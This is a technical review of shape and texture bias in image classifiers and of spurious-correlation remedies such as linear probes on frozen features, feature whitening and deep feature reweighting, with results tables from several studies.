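
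In a comparison of 16 high-performing networks trained with the same settings, shape bias rose with ImageNet accuracy. AlexNet does not fit that pattern, because it had the lowest accuracy and the highest shape bias of the four networks above.

### Shape in the hidden layers

A network can extract shape information and still classify images by texture. Hermann and colleagues froze AlexNet and ResNet-50 and trained logistic regression on the outputs of their hidden layers to identify either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. With 16 categories, random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

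Using features from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier identified 77.9% of shapes and 65.6% of textures. Using the corresponding layer of ResNet-50, it identified 66.2% of shapes and 80.9% of textures. Accuracy on shape declined in later layers, so the final stages of both networks seem to discard shape information. The remaining information is still usable, and Kirichenko and colleagues later reduced a network's reliance on texture by retraining only its last layer.

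Hermann and colleagues also tested how easily networks learn shape when the labels require it. They used pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, and treated the large letter as the shape and the small ones as the texture. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. AlexNet also learned the large letter faster and from fewer examples.

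### A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters

Models much larger than AlexNet can have a much higher shape bias. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, the highest for any vision model at the time. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them.

Shape bias does not consistently rise or fall with the number of parameters. It fell as parameters increased from GoogLeNet to ResNet-50 to VGG-16, but ViT-22B is far larger than all three and has a far higher shape bias. This comparison does not show that size caused the increase, because ViT-22B also has a different architecture and learned from about 4 billion images, compared with 1.3 million in ImageNet. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted images came within 6 points of ViT-22B's shape bias with less than one eight-hundredth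 of the parameters.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and found that vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard CNNs. They also tested five ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause errors. Shape bias increased with the amount of adversarial training, but the adversarially trained networks performed worse on images with ordinary distortions, and rotating images by 90 degrees reduced their accuracy by 50%. A higher shape bias therefore does not guarantee better performance on unfamiliar images.

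Filter size may also affect shape bias. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) found that a network with very large convolutional filters had a much higher shape bias than CNNs with small ones. A version of the network with 3-by-3 filters had almost the same shape bias as ResNet-152. This may help explain AlexNet's result. Its first layer has 11-by-11 filters, compared with 7-by-7 in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and 3-by-3 in VGG-16. This order roughly matches the order of their shape biases. Four networks are too few to confirm the link, but filter size is one difference between them that has little to do with capacity.

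### Weaknesses of the shape-bias score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not measure how well a network recognizes either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model can score highly by getting the shape right in a few images and answering nonsense for the rest.

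Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of ResNets in steps from 32 bits to 2. The networks became less accurate on ImageNet, but their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. On a new test that scores shape and texture separately, they became worse at recognizing both. Degrading a network can therefore raise its shape bias without improving its use of shape, and AlexNet's low accuracy may have contributed to its high shape bias in the same way.

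The new test has 6,000 images from 20 classes, ten that people recognize mainly by shape (such as hourglasses) and ten that they recognize mainly by texture (such as brain coral). The researchers processed the images to isolate the relevant cue. They ranked all the labels by the model's output and scored each image as 1 divided by the rank of the correct label, so a correct label in second place scores 1/2. Texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average shape and texture scores.

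ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The 0.49 also depends on the choice of classes, since easier textures would raise it. Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in every model they tested from OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of vision transformers pretrained on very large image collections. On the cue-conflict images, only one of the three OpenCLIP models had such a preference. The new test supports the view that large pretrained models can favor shape, but it does not separate the effects of model size and training data.

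The cue-conflict images may also favor texture, because style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the background texture raised models' shape bias, even though the object's shape stayed the same.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to tests that force a network to choose between two cues. A network may follow texture in a conflict because the texture is more prominent, yet depend more on shape in ordinary photographs. They also note that the texture in cue-conflict images carries colour and fragments of shape. Participants in the 2018 study, they add, answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them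 to respond to shape.

They instead weakened one cue and measured how much accuracy remained. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and suppressed shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid disrupts the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

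| Model | Parameters | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 5 million | 80% | 22% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 26 million | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 26 million | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| EfficientNet | 30 million | 87% | 24% | 89% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 87 million | 96% | 76% | 95% |
| Humans | – | 97% | 76% | 98% |

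The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs can depend heavily on local shape, though modern training reduces this dependence, and that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture.

The study did not include AlexNet. Its smallest network, MobileNetV3, was the most sensitive to the loss of texture, the opposite of what AlexNet's high shape bias would suggest for small models. Factors other than size also matter. The two ResNet-50s have the same number of parameters but differ by 34 points when local shape is suppressed, and EfficientNet does worse on that test than the basic ResNet-50 despite being slightly larger.

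*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) defends the original claim, arguing that suppression does not fully remove either cue. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They found that a nearly identical setting of the smoothing filter left about half of the texture signal. A network could therefore keep much of its accuracy after texture suppression by using the remaining texture.

Kayyam trained small networks on artificial images in which squares always had stripes and circles always had dots, so either cue was enough to identify the class. When tested on images with the textures swapped, the networks mostly classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam attributes this preference to the architecture of CNNs, but a network without convolutions also did better with texture alone, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Stripes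 and dots may be easier to learn than squares and circles of varying size and position.

The dispute is partly about what counts as shape. *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, the paper accompanying Kayyam's talk, argues that apparent evidence of shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments, not on the structure of the whole object. Burgert and colleagues count such fragments as local shape. Both accounts are therefore compatible with the view that a conventionally trained CNN depends heavily on local detail.

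## Linear probes on frozen features trained on biased data

Hermann and colleagues could decode both shape and texture from the hidden layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 because they trained a separate classifier for each cue, on images in which the cues conflicted. A probe's training data usually contain few or no such images, so the probe can lower its loss with either feature. DeGrave and colleagues trained a logistic regression on biased X-rays. It did badly on images from new hospitals, but their experiment couldn't show which features the model used.

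### Digits with a texture for each label

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew handwritten digits in ten textures, one for each digit, and varied the probability $p$ that an image had the texture assigned to its digit. The digit is the core feature and the texture is the spurious one. At $p=0.1$ the texture carries no information about the digit, and at $p=1$ it identifies the digit perfectly.

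The researchers fitted a logistic regression probe to each of ten fixed representations of these images. Seven came from pretrained networks, including two ResNets, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. Two came from networks with random weights, and one was the raw pixels. They tested each probe on matched images, which had the same correlation as the training set, and on conflicting images, in which the texture always belonged to a different digit. The table gives averages over all ten representations.

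| Probability of matching texture | Accuracy on matched images | Accuracy on conflicting images | Conflicting images classified by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.25 | 76.6% | 56.8% | 9.0% |
| 0.50 | 86.1% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 0.75 | 91.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| 1.00 | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% |

When texture perfectly predicted the digit in the training data, the probes classified 98.7% of matched images correctly, but only 0.5% of conflicting ones. This was worse than guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time, because the probes almost always predicted the digit associated with the texture.

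Accuracy on conflicting images fell by 21 points as $p$ rose from 0.10 to 0.75, and by another 38 points between 0.75 and 1. Part of the reason is that a perfect texture is much more informative. With ten digits, the texture provides

$$\log_2 10+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{9}$$

bits of information about the label, which is 1.7 bits at $p=0.75$ and 3.3 bits at $p=1$. Another likely reason is that a quarter of the training images contradict the texture at $p=0.75$, so a probe that relied on texture alone would get them wrong. At $p=1$ there are no exceptions, as in the X-ray datasets where the source determined the label.

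Colour does not explain the result. In a version with four digits and grey textures, accuracy on conflicting images was 81.4% at $p=0.25$ and 2.6% at $p=1$. Lowering the quality of the training images while keeping texture perfectly predictive didn't help, and the probes for all ten digits got only 3.8% of conflicting images right.

Park and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from CIFAR-10, adding a faint texture for each class. Probes trained on seven representations at $p=1$ scored 100% on matched images and 11.4% on conflicting ones. Without the texture, these probes scored 35.6%, compared with 65.9% for probes trained at $p=0.1$, so they had learned something about the objects but much less than they could have. Probes trained at $p=1$ classified 28.2% of conflicting images correctly with the faintest texture and 7.8% with the strongest.

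### Smaller and more restricted probes

If low capacity protected a probe from shortcuts, restricting the probe further should improve its accuracy on conflicting images. Park and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights over a thousandfold range, and at every setting a more predictive texture still lowered accuracy on conflicting images.

They also reduced the number of features with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the features vary most. A probe on 128 dimensions has only 1,290 trained numbers for the ten digits, compared with 20,490 for a probe on the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. The smaller probes were no more accurate on conflicting images:

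| Probability of matching texture | All features | 128 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 58.9% | 55.1% |
| 0.75 | 38.3% | 37.5% |
| 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

PCA could reduce capacity unevenly, discarding the digit's shape and keeping the texture. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since accuracy at $p=0.1$ fell by only 4 points.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested a different restriction. They trained probes on the internal activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. Some of these probes used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts the activations into thousands of numbers called latents. Most latents are zero for any given text, and ideally each one corresponds to a single concept. The researchers chose the latents that differed most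 between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and fitted logistic regression to those alone.

Researchers hoped that sparse probes, which use only a few meaningful features, would generalize better. They tested this on eight tasks with altered data, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The sparse probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on all the activations.

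Kantamneni and colleagues chose three tasks on which the sparse probes had done poorly and tested whether spurious latents were the cause. They fitted a probe with eight latents to each task, then had one language model describe each latent and another rank the descriptions by relevance to the task. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the highest-ranked latent responded to mentions of living rooms and the lowest-ranked to materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the highest-ranked latent raised the AUC on altered data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for a task on logical entailment. The researchers concluded that the third task, recognizing politicians, needed all eight latents.

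Removing latents helped on two tasks, but only after a language model judged which latents were relevant. The evidence about shortcuts is also indirect, because translating a text can disrupt valid features as easily as spurious ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as promising for detecting simple spurious features but often unsuccessful on data unlike the training data.

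### Why high-variance features need less weight

A linear probe is influenced by how much each feature varies, as well as by the strength of the penalty and the number of features. An $L_2$ penalty favors high-variance directions because they need smaller weights to have the same effect on the output. Holstege and colleagues show that these directions are still favored without a penalty if the probe can separate the classes. The probe then approaches the max-margin classifier, which minimizes $\|w\|^2$ subject to $y_i(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1$ for every example, where the features $x_i$ are assumed to have an average of zero.

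Let $u_1,u_2,\dots$ be the perpendicular directions in which the features are uncorrelated, and $\lambda_k$ the variance along direction $u_k$. In mathematical terms, these are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Now divide each example's position along a direction by the standard deviation, and multiply the classifier's weight by the same amount:

$$z_{ik}=\frac{u_k\cdot x_i}{\sqrt{\lambda_k}},\qquad v_k=\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,(u_k\cdot w).$$

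The two factors cancel in the classifier's output, so $w\cdot x_i=v\cdot z_i$ and the constraints stay the same. The squared length of $w$ is the sum of its squared components along the directions $u_k$, and each of these components equals $v_k/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. The quantity to minimize is therefore

$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

These are the same terms as in the penalized loss. Training the probe on the whitened features $z_i$ instead of $x_i$ removes the preference for high-variance directions. All directions then have variance 1, and the quantity to minimize becomes $\sum_k v_k^2$.

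An example with two features shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the bird feature equals the label, 1 or −1, and that the background feature is 5 or −5 and agrees with the label in 90% of examples. If the two labels are equally common, the covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\4&25\end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are 25.65 and 0.35. The direction with the larger eigenvalue lies almost entirely along the background feature. The table compares two classifiers whose output is always 1 or −1.

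| Classifier | Weight on bird | Weight on background | Quantity to minimize before whitening | Quantity to minimize after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Background only | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

For the bird classifier, $v_1^2$ is 0.66 and $v_2^2$ is 0.34, so the sum before whitening is $0.66/25.65+0.34/0.35\approx1$, and almost all of it comes from the low-variance direction. The background feature is five times as large as the bird feature, so the background classifier can use a weight of 0.2. This makes its sum only a twenty-fifth of the bird classifier's, an advantage that whitening removes.

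The background classifier is still wrong on 10% of the examples, so it has to memorize them to satisfy the constraints. Holstege and colleagues made memorization possible in a simulation by adding noise features, much as Sagawa and colleagues did in their theorem. They used 1,000 training examples with the same 5-to-1 scale and 90% agreement as above, and added a little noise to both features. Ordinary logistic regression became less accurate on the minority groups as the number of noise features grew. With whitening, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than examples, and remained well above that of ordinary logistic regression when there were more.

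They also proved what the whitened classifier converges to when both the examples and the noise features are numerous, with more noise features than examples. Write $\rho$ for the correlation between the label and the background, $\sigma^2$ for the noise in each of the two features, and $\zeta=1+\sigma^2$. The contributions of the two features to the output approach

$$\text{bird: }\frac{\zeta-\rho^2}{\zeta^2-\rho^2},\qquad \text{background: }\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\zeta^2-\rho^2}.$$

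Neither expression depends on the scale of the background feature. With the simulation's values ($\rho=0.8$ and $\sigma^2=0.01$), the bird contributes 0.97 and the background 0.02. Without whitening, a rough calculation that treats the noise of different examples as unrelated gives 0.48 for the bird and 0.41 for the background. On a minority example, the bird and background point in opposite directions, so the features contribute only 0.07 towards the correct answer without whitening, compared with 0.95 with it.

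The formula also shows that whitening stops helping as $\rho$ approaches 1, because the two contributions become equal. If the background always matches the bird, the training data contain no information about which one determines the label, and rescaling the features cannot add any.

Whitening can also make the probe worse when there are about as many features as examples. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and whitening magnifies them so much that the probe can use them to memorize the training examples. To limit this, Holstege and colleagues adjust the estimated variances before whitening.

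### Whitening on three benchmarks

For Waterbirds and CelebA, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the biased training set, froze it and fitted logistic regression to its final features. They did the same with BERT for MultiNLI. They weighted the classes equally in the two image tasks and chose the penalty by class-balanced validation accuracy, so the method needed no group labels.

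On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with unprocessed features and by 23.6 points compared with standardization, which scales each feature to a variance of 1 but leaves the correlations between features in place. Standardization was therefore about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. Whitening also produced a statistically significant gain on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI.

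To check whether the probes favoured high-variance directions, the researchers divided the variance of each probe's output by the squared length of its weights. This ratio would be 25 for the background classifier in the example above and 1 for the bird classifier. The ratio was high for ordinary probes and much lower after whitening.

It fell on MultiNLI too, although worst-group accuracy there hardly changed. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that a model may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Another possible explanation is that the spurious correlation accounts for little of MultiNLI's difficulty, as Bell and colleagues found. Whitening helps only if the spurious feature has higher variance than the core feature. If the core feature has the higher variance, whitening removes a useful preference for it.

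A whitened probe has the same number of weights as an ordinary one and can represent the same linear functions, yet whitening changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. The scale of the features, which the pretrained network determines, can therefore affect how much a probe relies on the background even when the probe's capacity stays the same.

### Frozen and trainable encoders

A frozen encoder cannot adapt its features to a shortcut, so a probe might still rely on shortcuts less than a network trained end to end. Park and colleagues also trained a small CNN and a ResNet-18 end to end on the CIFAR-10 photographs with added textures. The table compares these networks with the probes on conflicting images.

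| Probability of matching texture | Frozen: correct | Frozen: classified by texture | Trainable: correct | Trainable: classified by texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 56.9% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.50 | 50.8% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
| 0.75 | 44.9% | 29.3% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 1.00 | 11.4% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

When half or three quarters of the textures matched, the trainable networks classified far more images by texture than the probes on frozen representations did. But they were also worse at recognizing objects when the texture was uninformative (30.5% compared with 56.9%). Most of the frozen representations came from networks pretrained on large image collections, so their advantage may come from better features rather than from freezing. Training the same pretrained encoders end to end would be a fairer comparison.

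The trainable networks also changed quickly when their training data changed. A network trained with uninformative textures classified 6.8% of conflicting images by texture. After one further pass through data in which texture was highly predictive, that share rose to 82.7%. Freezing the encoder would preserve its features, but a new probe trained on the same biased data could still learn to rely on texture.

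Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, examined the extreme case, a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. They trained on 2,066 images, using DINOv2 in three ways: frozen with a linear readout, frozen with a three-layer readout, and fully trainable with the three-layer readout. Under ordinary training, the fully trainable version had a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%.

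A network that used only the background would have got every conflicting test image wrong, so this one must have used the birds to some extent. The training labels did not favor the birds over the background, so the pretrained features are the most likely explanation. The researchers located the background direction in the features by comparing images of 64 birds, each shown on both land and water. When they blocked the use of the background, readouts on the frozen encoder were nearly as accurate as training on balanced data. The frozen features therefore contained enough information about the birds to reach that accuracy, but the biased labels alone were not enough to separate it from information about the background.

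Shortcuts that a linear classifier learns can also persist when the encoder becomes trainable. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) introduces a method for naming spurious correlations directly from a classifier's weights, using features from a model that represents words and images in the same space. The method compares the weights for each class with word representations, removes words relevant to any class, and keeps the closest of the rest. It works even if the data contain no exceptions to the correlations. The correlations it found persisted after full fine-tuning and also affected other networks, reducing accuracy on the tested ImageNet classes by up to 95%.

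The clearest result in favour of training only the last part of a model comes from language models. Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *BeliefSim*, trained three of them to predict whether a particular person would believe a news claim, given the person's demographic group and some of their beliefs. In one version they trained only small classification heads on the frozen models. In the other they also updated the models themselves. The paper calls this full fine-tuning, although its training details describe low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights. The researchers then removed or changed the shortcut feature and counted how often the prediction changed:

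| Model | Original surveys: head only | Original surveys: model updated | New participants: head only | New participants: model updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| Mistral | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training only the heads never led to more changes, but the differences were small except for Qwen on the new participants, where training only the head also gave higher accuracy (92.4% compared with 89.3%).

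This is consistent with the results for textured digits, because demographic details were probably a much weaker shortcut. When Borah and colleagues gave the models the same kinds of information in a prompt, adding demographic details to beliefs improved accuracy by at most 1.2 points. A head gains little accuracy from a feature that predicts so little, whereas a perfectly matching texture predicts every label. A low rate of change is also not always desirable, since demographic groups can differ in what they believe.

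### Better frozen features

Waterbirds lies between these two cases, with a strong correlation and 240 exceptions in the training set. In *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, using frozen features from a range of pretrained networks. With features from the vision transformer ViT-H-14, worst-group accuracy was 90.1%, slightly above the 89.2% they list for a whole ResNet-50 trained with group DRO.

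Their results for encoders pretrained on ImageNet were much lower, and larger encoders helped only a little. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.2% with ResNet-18 to 69.7% with ResNet-50, then fell to 67.1% with ResNet-152. Among seven sizes of RegNetY, another family of CNNs, the smallest gave 62.2% and the others between 64.6% and 67.5%, with no clear trend. Patch size made more difference than model size for vision transformers. Moving from the base model to the large one raised worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points, whereas reducing the patches from 32 by 32 pixels to 16 by 16 raised it by about 7 points.

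Pretraining data had the largest effect. Some encoders were pretrained on SWAG, a collection of hashtag-labelled photographs much larger than ImageNet, and some of those were then trained further on ImageNet. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of the linear classifiers.

| Encoder | ImageNet | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY 16GF | 64.6% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| RegNetY 32GF | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
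| ViT-B-16 | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ViT-L-16 | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |
| ViT-H-14 | – | 82.1% | 90.1% |

Replacing ImageNet pretraining with SWAG raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 16 points with the architecture unchanged. Larger encoders also did better within each SWAG column. In all of these comparisons, only a linear classifier was trained on the biased data, so the improvement came from the frozen features and not from a simpler classifier.

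The gap between overall and worst-group accuracy also shrank, from 15.4 points with ResNet-50 to 5.1 with the best ViT-H-14. This suggests that the probes relied less on the background as well as becoming more accurate in general.

Probes compare less favourably with end-to-end training. For an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, Mehta and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 69.7% with frozen features and list 72.6% for ordinary training of the whole network. Other studies that trained the whole of the same architecture got between 60.0% and 85.5%, depending on the settings. Freezing this encoder therefore brought no clear benefit.

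The average accuracies in that comparison, 85.1% for the probe and 97.3% for the whole network, are probably not comparable. The whole network's worst-group accuracy was 72.6%, so its plain average over test images could not exceed about 97.0%. The 97.3% is therefore most likely a weighted average, with the groups weighted as Sagawa and colleagues did.

The paper's title also understates what the method needs. Mehta and colleagues trained without group labels, but they chose the learning rate and penalty by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation images. They tested only on Waterbirds, and birds make up much of what a general image encoder learns to recognize.

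Park and colleagues' results are consistent with better features helping, within limits. When the texture predicted the label poorly, accuracy on conflicting digits depended mainly on how well a linear classifier could read the digit's shape from the representation. A good encoder can make the core feature easy to use, and the exceptions in Waterbirds then favor a probe that uses it. But when the texture predicted the label perfectly, probes on a set of encoders that included modern pretrained ones got almost every conflicting digit wrong on average.

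### The image encoder of a multimodal model

Models with good general-purpose features also rely on spurious cues in ordinary photographs. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) found in *SpurLens* that models that answer questions about images recognized objects less reliably outside their usual surroundings. One model, Llama-3.2, recognized fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse.

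The researchers removed the language part of such models to see whether it was responsible. They averaged the image encoder's features over each photograph and trained logistic regression to recognize each class in HardImageNet, a set of ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues. They then compared accuracy on the images where the cues were most and least evident. The difference averaged about 6 percentage points, close to the 5.9 points for Qwen2-VL, a complete multimodal model. Varying the number and mix of training images changed its size, but almost every class still showed a difference.

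Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the spurious bias is in the image encoder. In support of this, instructing the complete models to ignore misleading backgrounds did not remove their bias. But the logistic regression could also have learned the correlation from its own training images, in which objects usually appear in their typical surroundings. Some of the difference may not come from shortcuts, since an object in an unusual place may also be smaller or partly hidden. Training the probe on images where the cue is equally common with and without the object would help separate bias in the encoder from bias in the probe.

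## Retraining only the last layer on balanced data

A probe trained on biased data can rely on a spurious feature even when its frozen features also contain the core feature. Holstege and colleagues reduced this reliance by rescaling the features. Another remedy is to leave the features unchanged and fit the same kind of linear classifier to data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. If the new classifier does well on the minority groups, the features contained enough information about the core feature, and the old classifier gave it too little weight.

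### Bias in the classification layer

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, asked whether the high worst-group error of large models comes from their features or from the final layer that combines them. They plotted the features of a network trained in the ordinary way and found that examples from the same group clustered together reasonably well, so the features separated groups that the final layer confused.

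They tested two corrections that leave the features alone. Classifier retraining freezes the network and fits a new final layer, for example on data with the larger groups subsampled. Threshold correction keeps the final layer too and changes only the score at which the network switches from one label to the other. If $s(x)$ is the network's score for "blond" and $a(x)$ is the spurious attribute, the rule

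$$s(x)>0\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad s(x)>t_{a(x)},$$

with a separate threshold for each value of the attribute, chosen on validation data.

Separate thresholds can work because the groups' scores differed by a consistent shift. Suppose that signs of being a man lower the score for "blond" by 4. A blond man whose hair alone would give him a score of 2 then gets −2, which is below the usual threshold of 0, so the network classifies him as non-blond. A threshold of −4 for men corrects the error. However, using these thresholds requires knowing the attribute of every new image, whereas retraining requires it only for the images used to fit the new layer.

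Both corrections were competitive with methods that change how the whole network trains. With a correction, larger models could also have lower worst-group error than smaller ones, although Menon and colleagues limit this claim to "certain settings". Sagawa and colleagues had found the same reversal when they trained whole models on subsampled data. Menon and colleagues' result suggests that balancing only the final layer's data can be enough to produce it.

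### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned classifier retraining into a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR). It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the full, biased training set in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest. For a ResNet-50, this leaves 2,048 features per image.
3. Take validation images that the network has not trained on, keep all of the smallest group and subsample the others to the same size.
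4. Standardize the features and fit logistic regression to the balanced images.
5. Repeat the fit ten times with different random subsamples and average the weights.

For two classes with labels $y_i$ of 1 or −1, each fit minimizes

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot f(x_i)+b)}\right)+\tau\sum_j |w_j| .$$

The $L_1$ penalty on the absolute values of the weights sets many weights to exactly zero and so drops features that help little. Kirichenko and colleagues tuned only the penalty's strength, $\tau$. They fit the classifier on half of the validation data and used the other half to compare values of $\tau$.

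The table gives the test accuracies. The averages weight each group by its share of the training set.

| Dataset | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: retrained | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ordinary | Average: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
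| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining one layer did about as well as group DRO on three of the four datasets, although group DRO trains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data. On Waterbirds, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy fell from 23 points to about 1, so the new classifier relied much less on the background. The gain on MultiNLI was smaller, but that dataset is a weak test.

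### What the improvement comes from

The final layer is linear and has the same number of inputs before and after retraining, so its capacity can't explain the gain. The new layer is also large enough to memorize its training data. The smallest Waterbirds group has 133 validation images, so each fit uses at most 532 images, which a linear classifier on 2,048 features can normally fit exactly. Without the $L_1$ penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 87.7%, 13 points above ordinary training.

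The comparison is cleaner for features that were never fine-tuned on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, left its features unchanged and fitted the last layer to balanced Waterbirds images. They reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy. Mehta and colleagues had reached 69.7% with the same kind of features and a classifier fitted to the biased training set. The two studies differ in their penalties and other details, but the balanced data are the most likely explanation for most of the 19-point difference, especially since the balanced set had only about a ninth as many images as the biased one.

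An appendix to the paper also tests whether training only the last layer helps once the data are balanced. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Network before it sees the balanced images | Layers trained on the balanced images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned on the biased data | Last | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | Last | 88.7% | 73.1% |
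| Pretrained on ImageNet only | All | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| Trained on the biased data from random weights | Last | 53.9% | 85.0% |

The second and third rows both start from the same pretrained network and use balanced data. Training every layer was slightly better than training only the last on Waterbirds and 11 points better on CelebA, so restricting training to a linear classifier did not help by itself. Fine-tuning on the larger, biased dataset first did help. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy after retraining from 73.1% to 88.3%, even though the fine-tuned network's final layer misclassified most blond men before retraining.

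Training fewer layers did help in one experiment, where Kirichenko and colleagues reset part of the fine-tuned network and retrained it from scratch. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.1% when they reset only the last layer, 90.7% when they reset the last block of layers and 35.6% when they reset the whole network. A few hundred images are enough to fit a linear classifier but far too few to train a 50-layer network from scratch.

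The most direct evidence that balance matters comes from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). LaBonte and colleagues had reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer on held-out data helped even when that data was as imbalanced as the training set. If that were so, something about retraining itself would reduce reliance on shortcuts.

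Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training data and for the held-out data used to retrain the last layer, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data had a higher ratio than the original training data. When the held-out data had a lower ratio, retraining reduced worst-group accuracy. A retrained layer also had nearly the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at the same ratio, and the correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

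The same held on the four standard benchmarks with their usual group shares. Without class balancing, retraining on held-out data with the same imbalance either lowered worst-group accuracy or changed it by less than one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues attribute the 2023 result to hidden differences in balance. On Waterbirds, for example, the held-out images came from the validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

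They had first suspected a different mechanism, in which the retrained layer benefits from converging to the max-margin classifier. But the layer had still not converged after ten times the usual number of training steps. Theories of reweighting and whitening that assume this convergence should therefore be treated with caution, since a classifier trained for a normal length of time may not be close to the max-margin one.

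### Decoding the core feature

Retraining the last layer on balanced data is also a way to measure what a network has learned. If a linear classifier can predict the label from the network's features when the spurious feature doesn't help, the core feature is decodable from them. This separates the quality of the features from the weights the final layer gives them, whereas ordinary worst-group accuracy combines the two.

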